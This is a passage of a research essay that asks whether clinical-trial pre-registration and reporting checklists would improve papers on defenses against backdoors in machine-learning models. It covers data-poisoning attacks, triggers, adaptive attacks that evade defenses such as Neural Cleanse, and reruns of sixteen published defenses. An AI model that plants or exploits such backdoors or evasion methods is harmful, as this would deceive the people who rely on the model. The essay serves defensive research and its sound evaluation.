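# Pre-registration and reporting checklists for backdoor defense papers: would the clinical-trial regime transfer?

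## How backdoor defenses are tested and how clinical trials are registered

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a backdoored classifier may read road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. A backdoor defense is a method that detects poisoned data or backdoored models, or removes the backdoor. The first backdoor attacks date from 2017 and the first defenses from 2018. In *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge" on how researchers evaluate these defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) counted about 180 defense papers at nine leading security and AI conferences by 2025.

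The people who invent a backdoor defense usually also design and run the experiments that test it. They choose the attacks and datasets, and they see the results before deciding which to publish. Medicine has long had the same problem with trials of drugs and devices. From the 1990s onwards, it developed a regime that requires researchers to publicly register the outcomes they will measure before the first patient enrols, and to report the finished trial against a checklist. Whether a similar regime would help with backdoor defenses depends partly on how closely a defense experiment resembles a trial, and partly on how well the regime has worked in medicine, where its record is mixed.

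### The defense experiment

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to M of the N training examples, where M is much smaller than N. The trigger might be a patch of bright pixels in a corner or a faint pattern over the whole image. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the label of each altered image to a target class. During training, the model learns the ordinary task from the unaltered examples and a shortcut from the trigger to the target class from the altered ones. The ratio M/N is called the poisoning rate, and experimenters often set it to 1% or 5%. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so a person who checks images against labels finds nothing wrong. Some attackers insert malicious code into the training pipeline or edit the model's weights directly, without altering the data.

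A defender can act before training by inspecting the dataset and discarding suspicious examples. A defender who controls the training run can also change the procedure itself. Anti-Backdoor Learning identifies the examples that the model fits suspiciously fast and then trains the model to forget them, because a trigger is easier to fit than a real object. After training, the defender may have only the finished model. Neural Cleanse, a well-known defense for that situation, computes for each class the smallest pattern that pushes images of other classes into it, and flags a class whose pattern is abnormally small. Defenders often cannot choose the stage at which they act. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may never see the training data. A customer who sends data to a company's closed fine-tuning service can clean the data but cannot inspect the resulting model.

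Tests of backdoor defenses use two basic measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor activates, and a defense tries to lower it. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and a defense should not reduce it.

An invented example shows why a reader needs both. A classifier sorts photographs into ten classes and trains on 50,000 of them. An attacker alters 500, a poisoning rate of 1%, so that a white square means "truck". The test set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 from each class. On these the backdoored model gets 9,400 right, a clean accuracy of 94%, and nothing looks amiss. The experimenters then add the white square to the 9,000 test photographs that do not show trucks. The model calls 8,730 of them trucks, which gives an ASR of 97%. Two defenses produce the following results:

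| | ASR | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 97% | 94% | 60 minutes |
| Defense A | 5% | 89% | 90 minutes |
| Defense B | 0% | 10% | 65 minutes |

Defense B has the better ASR because its model now answers "cat" to every photograph and so never answers "truck", which also makes the model useless. Defense A is the useful one, although it lowers clean accuracy by five points and takes 50% more training time. The ASR also depends on how the experimenters choose to measure it. If they had put the square on the 1,000 truck photographs as well, and had counted every answer of "truck" as a success for the attacker, Defense A would have scored about 13% with the same model.

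The five-point loss was measured on a model that had a backdoor. A cautious user will also apply the defense to models that have none, and a no-attack test measures how many points those models lose. Compute overhead is the time, hardware and memory that a defense adds to the pipeline. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs around it. Against Neural Cleanse, a trigger that covers the whole image may work, because then no small pattern reveals the target class.

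These choices multiply into a large number of possible experiments. Abad and colleagues compared 16 defenses using five attacks, three image datasets, four model architectures and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus a rate of zero for the no-attack test. This required more than 3,000 experiments, or close to 200 for each defense. An ordinary defense paper with far fewer experiments can still produce more results than it has room to print, and some of those results will be more flattering than others.

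### What medicine requires

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish according to what they show. A company may never publish a failed trial. Researchers may publish a trial but leave out an unfavorable result. They may also switch outcomes, which means reporting different outcomes from the ones they specified in advance without disclosing the change.

The systematic review *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reprints an example from a trial of focused ultrasound for tremor. The registered primary outcome (the single measure, chosen in advance, used to judge a study's main claim) was the severity of complications from the device and the procedure. A tremor score was only a secondary outcome, with follow-up to about 12 months. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three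 months, so the trial's main question had shifted from harm to benefit. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, so the concern is mainly with changes they don't disclose.

Medicine uses four measures against these faults: trial registration, posting of results, a reporting checklist and enforcement. It introduced them at different times, and another field could adopt one without the others.

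A registry is a public, time-stamped record of study plans. The first large registries for clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN Registry, opened in 2000. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) complained that registration was still largely voluntary and that registries held only a small proportion of trials. Its 11 member journals announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule took effect for trials that began recruiting from 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 before the policy to 22,714 one month after it took effect, according to a later ICMJE update, *Clinical Trial Registration*.

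The editors also had to prevent vague entries. Some drug companies had been entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Is This Clinical Trial Fully Registered?*, adopted a list of 20 fields from a World Health Organization advisory group, including the intervention, the target sample size and the primary outcome. Researchers must also state when the outcome will be measured, as in "blood pressure at 12 months". The editors exempted early trials that mainly study toxicity or how the body processes a drug. They let each journal decide whether to require registration for trials that explore the biology of a disease or gather preliminary data, because compulsory registration there might slow innovation.

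ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, a statement of the editors' policy, states that the purpose of registration is to prevent selective publication and selective reporting. Registration doesn't itself prevent either, but it makes both visible, because anyone can compare a paper with its registry entry or notice an entry that no paper followed. This works only if researchers register early enough. Retrospective registration, after enrolment has begun or even after the analysis, is much weaker evidence of what they had planned.

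A registry entry with no published paper shows that a result is missing but not what it was, unless the sponsor also posts the results. According to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration*, the journal editors' policy covers registration only. In the United States, a 2007 law requires summary results of certain trials to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not any journal wants them. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker, dates the law's practical effect only to trials with results due after January 2018. Sponsors now have one year from the end of a trial to post its results. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the requirement and were past their deadline had no results on the site.

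The reporting checklist addresses a different problem, which is that published papers can leave out information. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists what a report of a randomised trial must contain. It dates from 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Under the instructions in EQUATOR Network's *The CONSORT reporting checklist*, authors state where in the manuscript each item is reported or why it is not.

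Some items in EQUATOR Network's *CONSORT reporting guideline for writing clinical trial research articles* are quite detailed. For each prespecified outcome, authors must give the variable they measured, the metric (such as a final value or a change from baseline), the method of aggregation (such as a median or a proportion) and the time point. They must list any outcome or analysis that they did not prespecify, with the reason. They must also give the registry number and the date of registration, so that a reader can compare the article with the registry entry. CONSORT does not prescribe how to design or run a trial, so researchers can run a poor trial and still satisfy every item by reporting it fully.

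The 2001 CONSORT checklist had only one item on harms, as Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues (2013) recount in *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, and evidence was accumulating that trial reports covered benefits far better. In 2004 the CONSORT group therefore issued a harms extension with ten recommendations, including that authors define each adverse event, give its absolute risk in each arm of the trial and describe which participants withdrew because of harms. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced the extension. It modified 13 items of the main checklist and added three, so that authors would report harms and benefits on the same form, and CONSORT 2025 has since incorporated items on harms. The 2022 statement defines harms broadly as all the possible adverse consequences of an intervention, the direct opposite of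 its benefits, against which readers must compare them. It advises authors to avoid the word "safe", since it can suggest that there were no harms. It also cites a figure that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides that occurred.

Enforcement requires someone who can refuse or punish. Journal editors can refuse a paper, and the 2005 rule relies on that power alone. The FDA can send a preliminary notice and then a formal Notice of Noncompliance. If the sponsor does not correct the violation within 30 days, fines can reach $10,000 a day, according to FDA slides. The agency has used these powers sparingly. By mid-2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices since April 2021 had eight recipients and no fines. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and in October it sent noncompliance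 letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*). British law has become stricter on paper. Since 28 April 2026, under rules in the Health Research Authority's *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials*, a sponsor without a deferral or waiver commits an offence by failing to register a drug trial or to publish a summary of results within 12 months of its end.

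### Pre-registration and registered reports

Trial registration is the medical form of pre-registration, which means recording a study's plan before anyone knows the results. Researchers in psychology and economics also pre-register studies. Editors still see the results of a pre-registered study before deciding whether to publish it, so they can reject it if they find the results uninteresting.

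A registered report closes that gap. The authors submit only the plan, reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal accepts or rejects the paper before the results exist. Reviewers later check that the authors did what they had promised. Like pre-registration, this exposes the authors' choices, but it also prevents the editor from rejecting a paper because its results are disappointing. The drawback is that the authors have to wait for the reviewers before they start.

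### The proposed correspondence

In a backdoor study, the defense corresponds to the treatment, the undefended model to the control group, the fall in ASR to the benefit, and the loss of clean accuracy to the harm. That harm falls on ordinary inputs, which in most uses vastly outnumber triggered ones. The compute a defense requires corresponds to the burden of treatment, such as the clinic visits and expense that a patient bears even when a drug works and does no damage. The no-attack test resembles a trial of a preventive drug in people who may never fall ill. Most of them stand to gain nothing, so even a slight harm weighs heavily.

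Abad and colleagues already recommend that papers report a defense's harm, measured as clean accuracy when it runs on a model without a backdoor, and its burden, measured as execution time against the no-defense baseline on identical hardware. A medical-style regime would make this reporting a condition of publication. The developers of Defense A would register their primary outcome before running any experiments, for instance ASR against one specified attack at a poisoning rate of 1%. A checklist would then require them to report the five-point loss in clean accuracy and the extra half hour alongside that outcome. Conference organisers would take the role of journal editors and could reject a paper that lacked the registry entry or the checklist.

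## What published backdoor defense papers report and leave out

A reporting checklist is worth having only if papers leave out information readers need. Most of the evidence on whether backdoor defense papers do this comes from the survey part of *SoK*. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defense papers and recorded how researchers tested each defense and which kinds of results they reported.

### How the survey was made

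The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025. Five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and CVPR) published 133 of them, and four security conferences (IEEE S&P, NDSS, ACM CCS and USENIX Security) published 48. Of these 181 conference papers, 135 date from 2023 or later. Abad and colleagues added two defenses from other venues, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because researchers so often compare new defenses with them.

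For each paper, Abad and colleagues noted the stage at which the defense acts, what the defender must know about the model and trigger, what data or extra models the defender needs, and what the defender can change. They also counted the datasets, model types, attacks and rival defenses, and listed the measures each paper reported. They shared their coding file so others could check and extend it.

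The survey leaves out journals and smaller security conferences, as its authors acknowledge. It also stops before the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the conference that had supplied the most papers. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers measure the cost of backdoor defenses, still cites the 2025 version, so the survey's counts are probably the latest available.

### What the papers contain

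| Reported or considered in the paper | AI conferences | Security conferences | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | about 65% | about 80% | about 69% |
| Clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% | about 46% |
| Adaptive attacker | about 55% | about 67% | about 58% |
| Source code | – | – | about 80% |
| Execution time | – | – | about 5% |
| Stealthiness of the attack | – | – | 9 of 183 |

The overall figures for ASR and clean accuracy are averages of the two columns, weighted by the number of papers. A dash means the measure has only an overall figure.

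Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy, and almost none report execution time. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor. More papers have done so in recent years, but Abad and colleagues call the information vague.

Many authors also omit the ASR of the undefended model, so readers cannot tell whether a low ASR comes from a strong defense or a weak attack. In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues found that the Narcissus attack had an ASR below 0.2% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, even without a defense, so any defense tested in that setting would appear to have stopped it.

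The tests cover a narrow range of conditions. Authors typically use three datasets, one to three types of model and one to five attacks. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is by far the most common dataset, and most of the models belong to a single family of image classifiers, ResNet. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017. Authors usually compare their method with five or six earlier defenses, although a few papers include no comparison.

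This narrowness differs from a missing measurement because authors usually disclose it. Readers who see results for CIFAR-10 and ResNet know that the authors have shown nothing about large photographs or other kinds of model. But if a paper reports a low ASR without clean accuracy, readers cannot rule out a useless model like Defense B's.

### Which gaps are omissions

A missing figure is an omission only if the measure applies to the defense. Some defenses scan a finished model and label it "backdoored" or "clean". They don't change the model, so its clean accuracy stays the same. Their drawback is false alarms, so the appropriate measure is the false positive rate. Other defenses check each input and reject suspicious ones, and a false positive rate can also measure how often they reject ordinary users' inputs. Papers on a third group, defenses with a mathematical guarantee, report certified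 accuracy, the share of inputs on which the guarantee holds.

About 35% of the papers from AI conferences give no attack success rate (ASR). Many of them probably measure whether the defense worked in another way, since it is unlikely that a third of them never measured it at all. The 183 papers also include some that don't test a new defense in the usual sense. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025), for instance, studies how ordinary training settings affect a model's resistance to backdoors.

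But inapplicable measures can't explain the whole gap in clean accuracy reporting. At security conferences, about 80% of papers report ASR and only 39% report clean accuracy, so at least 41% report ASR without clean accuracy. The same subtraction gives at least 17% at AI conferences. Together, that is at least about 40 papers that report the standard measure of a defense's benefit but not the standard measure of its side effects. Some of them will have reported a false positive rate instead, so the number of papers that report no measure of side effects is unknown. Finding it would require a coding scheme that records whether each measure applies to each paper.

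Execution time is the clearest omission, because every defense takes time to run, yet only 5% of the papers, about nine, report it. That figure might be somewhat low if some papers described compute in other terms, such as the number of extra training rounds. Most papers would still omit execution time even if the true share were several times higher.

The figure for stealthiness, on the other hand, is little evidence of neglect in reporting, even at 9 of 183. Stealthiness is a property of the attack, namely how hard it is to notice the altered images or the traces they leave inside the model. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can choose attacks whose stealthiness is already known, and an author who does so has no need to measure it.

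A link to code does not guarantee that the code runs. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) recounts that Olszewski and colleagues examined nearly 750 machine-learning papers from the same four security conferences over a decade. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those materials ran, which leaves about 18% of papers with working code. The 80% figure for backdoor defenses is high by comparison, and it is also higher than the share for some backdoor attacks. Lachnit and Karame found public code for 20 of 31 papers that proposed attacks on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. But the 80% figure does not measure how many of the defense repositories would run.

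In the survey's introduction, Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test adaptive attackers, yet they count an adaptive attacker in 58% of papers. Both could be true if most of those papers only discussed such an attacker and never ran the attack. As it stands, the count is better evidence than the statement in the introduction.

The second statement, in the conclusion, is that 73% of defenses "evaluate only on MNIST or CIFAR-10". Those papers would use at most two datasets each, but Abad and colleagues report elsewhere that three is typical. They probably mean that 73% of papers use at least one of the two, which is a much milder criticism. The counts in the survey's main text are a safer source to quote in support of a new rule.

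### How other audits compare

Recent audits of neighbouring areas of machine-learning security used some methods that would have helped here. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked for nine methodological faults in all 72 papers on the security of large language models, or on their use for security tasks, that appeared at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, discussed their differences, and took the hardest cases to a larger group. Their labels included "Does not apply" and "Unclear from text", to distinguish an irrelevant measure from a missing one.

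Every paper had at least one of the nine faults. The most common, failing to identify the exact model, was fully present in 73.6% of papers and partly present in another 12.5%. This is purely a reporting fault, since the authors had to choose a version to run anything, and the choice can affect results a good deal. When Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate speech detector, its accuracy was 88.7% with one version of GPT-4 and 77.2% with another. None of the authors who left out the version mentioned the problem. Across all nine faults, authors acknowledged 15.7% of cases.

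*The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley et al., 2026) applied a similar procedure to 66 papers that train agents by trial and error for tasks such as defending a network. Every paper had at least two of eleven faults, and the average was 5.8. Only 27 papers fully specified the agent's task, meaning what the agent could observe and do, how the environment responded, and what earned a reward.

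McFadden and colleagues also published how often their reviewers agreed, which gives a sense of the error in any count of this kind. Two people reading the same paper with the same definitions initially reached the same verdict 81.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was a respectable 0.71. The survey of backdoor defenses may well have less error on whether a paper prints an ASR, because that is easier to judge than whether a paper models a task correctly. Reviewers have more room to disagree about whether a paper "considers an adaptive attacker" or "discusses the effect on clean models".

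Audits of defenses against other attacks on language models have found similar gaps. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) names several defenses whose authors had tested no adaptive attack. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on attempts to make a model break its safety rules, and criticises them for relying on a few coarse measures such as ASR. Both papers show that the problem exists in these areas, but neither measures how common it is across a defined set of papers.

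The audits suggest that incomplete reporting is common across machine-learning security, including backdoor research. They can't be used to rank the fields, because each team looked for different faults and chose its papers by different rules.

### Faults that a printed number can hide

A survey of this kind records whether a paper reports a number, but not whether the number is correct. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks on federated learning, reviews the attacks' official code and finds bugs that made several attacks look more successful than they were. A survey would have counted the papers on those attacks as complete because they reported results.

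Xu and colleagues found a subtler fault in the clean accuracy figures of backdoor defenses. Many researchers rely on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that supplies attacks, backdoored models and a scoring system. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which raise its accuracy. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the configuration schedules the first reduction in adjustment size for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never takes effect. The backdoored models therefore start with lower clean accuracy than they should have. A defense that trains the model further recovers the missing accuracy, and the benchmark's rating records this gain as zero loss of accuracy.

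One member of the team read in full 48 defense papers that cite the benchmark, to find out how far the error had spread. Two of them, on the defenses TSBD and CGD, relied decisively on the affected results to claim that the defense does not reduce clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues reran both defenses with the released code on models that had effectively never been poisoned. Clean accuracy rose there too, so the gain could not have come from removing a backdoor. Two papers is a small share of the 48, and the count depends on one reader's judgement, but both papers would have met a checklist that only required reporting clean accuracy.

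### Omission and selective reporting

Suppose a paper reports ASR against four attacks and gives no clean accuracy. Its authors may have run only those four attacks and never measured clean accuracy. They may have run six attacks, measured clean accuracy each time, and left out two attacks and the accuracy column to save space. Or they may have left them out because the defense failed on those two attacks and lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Only the last case is selective reporting, but the survey can't be used to identify it because the published paper is the same in all three cases.

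Backdoor defense papers normally have no registry entry to compare them with, so a survey of them can show that a measure is missing, but not that anyone removed it. It also misses defenses that failed in testing and were never written up.

The pattern of omission offers some indirect evidence that large gaps in reporting can arise without any wish to conceal. If about 95% of papers leave out execution time, bad results are unlikely to be the main reason, because some of those defenses must be fast and their authors would have gained by saying so. Habit and reviewers who don't ask are a better explanation. Most papers in the audit by Evertz and colleagues also left out model versions, which could hardly embarrass anyone.

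Clean accuracy is harder to interpret. Close to half of all authors report it, so everyone in the field knows it exists and that readers want it. An author who leaves it out may have overlooked it, disliked the result, or proposed a defense to which it doesn't apply. The same is true of adaptive attacks, where a failed defense is a particularly unwelcome finding. These middling figures are consistent with a lot of selective reporting or none.

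Rerunning a defense on a dataset that its paper left out can show that the missing result would have been unfavourable, for example because the defense destroys clean accuracy there. It doesn't show whether the authors had seen that result.

If authors omit execution time out of habit, a checklist item for it should be enough, provided someone enforces it. A checklist does much less to prevent selective reporting, because authors who ran twenty configurations can still choose which one to report the required clean accuracy figure for. Readers can detect this only if they know what the authors had planned to run.

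Xu and colleagues show on a small scale what such a plan adds. Before the decisive part of their experiment, in which they swapped the training schedules of two attacks, they wrote their predictions in a dated file. The main prediction held: in 131 of 132 cases, the sign of the measured effect followed the schedule rather than the attack. In a further test with a 1% poisoning rate, they had to void the runs and recorded the predictions for them as failed. They hosted the file themselves, which is weaker than depositing it in an independent registry. But readers can at least find out which predictions failed, which they normally can't do for the 183 papers in the survey.

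## What happens when published defenses are run again under common settings

In the experimental half of *SoK*, Abad and colleagues ran 16 published defenses against the same attacks, on the same datasets and models. The results varied so much across settings that an author could make several of these defenses look excellent or useless by choosing the setting.

### How the experiments were set up

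Thirteen of the 16 defenses try to block or remove backdoors. Abad and colleagues used the other three, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, only to judge whether a finished model had a backdoor, and tested them separately.

The three datasets increase in difficulty: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1K). Three of the four architectures are convolutional networks, the kind on which researchers have developed most defenses. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a transformer. Among the attacks, BadNets adds a visible patch, Blended overlays a second image, WaNet slightly warps the picture, and AdvDoor adds a pattern computed to mislead the model. Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each.

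Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default settings in its official code. They argue that this is the only fair and realistic choice, since a defender who doesn't know the attack has little basis for tuning. But a defense's inventors usually choose its defaults on easier datasets, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defenses as a result.

Abad and colleagues also used judgement in choosing their sample. They took only defenses whose public code ran, wanted at least one from each major category, and favoured recent methods that were easy to integrate. They concede that testing 15 or so defenses out of 183 could look like cherry-picking. The criteria probably favour well-maintained methods, so the typical published defense may do worse than those tested. The study is also not fully independent, because four of its authors helped to invent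 BAN.

### A low ASR from a useless model

The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for 11 of the defenses, averaged over attacks and architectures. The first two columns of figures are for a poisoning rate of 1%, and the last is from the no-attack test.

| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 74% | about 75% | about 80% |
| AIBD | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
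| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| CBD | 46.0% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Scale-Up | 62.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 69.1% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 65.7% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

The first row averages the published undefended results, which are not broken down by poisoning rate, so it is only a rough baseline. The averages also leave out failed runs, which may be why BadExpert appears to improve on an undefended model.

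A paper that reported only attack success rate (ASR) could truthfully state that AIBD cut it from about 74% to 0.1%, and that the next best defense left it at 18%. But the model that AIBD produces correctly classifies only about 290 of the 10,000 clean test images in CIFAR-100, compared with about 8,000 for an undefended model trained on clean data and 100 for random guessing. The backdoor fails because the model can barely classify anything. Metasift has a milder form of the same problem, with a fairly low ASR but a clean accuracy of 12%.

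*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports clean accuracy throughout and includes a test with no attack. On CIFAR-10, its defense, AIBD, cut the average ASR from 99.7% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. With no attack, AIBD lowered accuracy by about one point. The paper also reports similar success on traffic signs in 43 classes, but it does not test AIBD on CIFAR-100.

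AIBD's design suggests that something went wrong in the rerun. AIBD first trains a model on the poisoned data, then changes each training image in small steps until the model misclassifies it. Poisoned images tend to need more steps. AIBD relabels the 20% of images that needed the most steps, retrains the model, and repeats this with smaller and smaller shares until accuracy is close to that of the first model. If the first model was accurate, this stopping rule should not produce a final accuracy of 2.9%. The default settings may not suit 100 classes, or the code may have failed some other way. We can't tell from the rerun whether the cause was one of these or a real weakness in the method. Still, a user who ran the code as supplied might well get the same useless model.

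### How much the setting matters

Metasift's ranking depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-1K, it is the only defense that works. Clean accuracy stays at about 71%, roughly the level of an undefended model, and ASR is at most 1.4% at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy is about 12% and ASR reaches 68% at the highest poisoning rate. Readers of a paper that tested only one of these datasets could not predict the result on the other.

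Abad and colleagues don't explain the gap, but Metasift's original purpose may account for part of it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues presented it in *META-SIFT* (2022) as a way to pick a small set of clean images, typically 1,000, for other defenses to use. A set of 1,000 would contain ten images per class for CIFAR-100, so 12% would be unsurprising if the rerun trained its models on a set of that size.

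Most defenses get worse as the dataset gets harder. PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own to override the attacker's, does very well on MNIST, with clean accuracy of about 99% and ASR below 10%. It is middling on CIFAR-100 and fails completely on ImageNet-1K. NAD, which retrains the model on clean images under the guidance of a second network, is among the best defenses on the two smaller datasets, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K is 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

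ASR becomes meaningless for such models. NAD's average ASR on ImageNet-1K is 50% even in the no-attack test, where there is no backdoor to activate. This is probably because each ruined model gives the same answer to every image, so its ASR is 100% if that answer is the attacker's target class and 0% otherwise. An average of 50% would then mean that half of the models always predict the target class. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) has a clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K at poisoning rates of both 1% and 20%. Its ASR is 0% at the lower rate, which an author could report as a perfect defense, and 100% at the higher rate.

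ABL also shows why a no-attack test can't replace measuring clean accuracy under attack. With no attack, its clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K is 69.7%, as good as with no defense, but at a poisoning rate of 0.5% its clean accuracy drops to 0.2%.

A defense's performance also depends on the network's architecture. Trap and Replace is designed to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can then replace. On CIFAR-100, it cuts ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on the transformer. On MNIST, several defenses preserve clean accuracy for convolutional networks but lose much of it for the transformer. Most defense papers test mainly ResNets, so their experiments would not have revealed these differences.

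The choice of trigger makes little difference on MNIST, where NAD and PDB reach an ASR of about 10–18% against BadNets, Blended and WaNet alike. On CIFAR-100, both can reduce ASR to 1% or less against simple, localised triggers, but Narcissus evades most defenses. AIBD and Metasift get the lowest ASR against Narcissus, but they reduce clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace is a more usable compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. Similarly, the three detectors catch successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but miss Narcissus.

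A defense that works against hard attacks may still fail against easy ones. BadNets is one of the oldest and simplest attacks, yet it succeeds 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 against Incompatibility Clustering, a defense that tries to separate poisoned from clean training data.

The effect of the poisoning rate is harder to interpret. Abad and colleagues conclude that defenses weaken as it rises, and on CIFAR-100 several do. ASR under Spectral Signatures, which discards statistical outliers from the training data, rises from 41% at the lowest poisoning rate to 95% at the highest. But NAD and PDB seem to improve between rates of 1% and 5%, with ASR falling from 33% to 21% and from 37% to 22%, respectively. This is probably an artefact of averaging across attacks. Narcissus, the hardest attack to defend against, is a clean-label attack, so it can alter only images of the target class. Those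 images make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at the two higher rates exclude Narcissus and are lower as a result. A registered outcome would therefore have to name the attack as well as the poisoning rate.

Many defenses also need a set of images known to be clean, and the papers that propose them usually test with a perfectly clean set. Zeng and colleagues tested defenses with sets that included some poisoned images. On traffic signs, I-BAU cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 13% with 1,000 clean images, but ASR was 82% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

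### A score for consistency

To summarise how far results depend on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). An experiment here is one combination of attack, model and poisoning rate, repeated on each dataset. For each experiment, they average the defense's ASR across the datasets, then measure how far each dataset's ASR lies from that average. MADS is the mean of these distances:

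MADS = (1 / (E × D)) × Σₑ Σᵢ |ASRₑ,ᵢ − μₑ|

E is the number of experiments, D the number of datasets, ASRₑ,ᵢ the ASR in experiment e on dataset i, and μₑ the average ASR in experiment e.

Suppose a defense leaves an ASR of 5%, 20% and 65% on the three datasets in one experiment. The average is 30%, and the distances from that average are 25, 10 and 35 points. In a second experiment, the ASRs are 10%, 10% and 40%, with an average of 20% and distances of 10, 10 and 20 points. The six distances total 110, so MADS is 110 / 6, or about 18 points. A score of zero means that, within each experiment, ASR is the same on every dataset.

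Most of the 13 defenses vary a great deal by this measure. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB score close to zero, and none is dependable. On ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy is about 2% with I-BAU and about 15% with Trap and Replace, and PDB doesn't work at all. Like ASR, MADS ignores clean accuracy, so a defense that ruins every model and leaves an ASR of 0% each time gets a perfect score. A defense that leaves an ASR of 95% each time also gets a perfect score.

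### Variation between identical runs

Training a neural network involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the images. To measure its effect, Abad and colleagues ran each defense ten times in one configuration, BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of those tested.

The measure that authors report most often is also the less repeatable one, so they can report results selectively without changing the dataset or attack. If a defense brings ASR below 10% in half of its runs, an author who runs it three times has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one such result to report. Abad and colleagues recommend that papers report the average and spread of several runs.

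The baselines also need checking. On ImageNet-1K, undefended ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 57.7% without an attack and about 64–65% under each of the five attacks. Poisoning is unlikely to raise accuracy that much, so the clean baseline probably came from a poor run or slightly different training. Anyone who judged a defense against that baseline would underestimate how much the defense reduces clean accuracy.

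### Defenses that did not finish

Abad and colleagues also timed the defenses, which few of the original papers had done. Spectral Signatures, CBD and Reback take about the same time whether or not the model has a backdoor. Some of the others run faster on clean models. Some run slower, perhaps because they keep searching for a backdoor that isn't there.

Incompatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB did not always finish within the ten hours that Abad and colleagues considered reasonable. Many runs on ImageNet-1K timed out after 10 or 24 hours, and others failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. Users with large datasets can't rely on a defense that never finishes, even if its ASR on MNIST is good.

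Including preparation and failed attempts, the study used up the annual computing allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Few groups could check other people's defenses on this scale, and requiring this much computation for every new paper would exclude most authors.

### Earlier comparisons of image defenses

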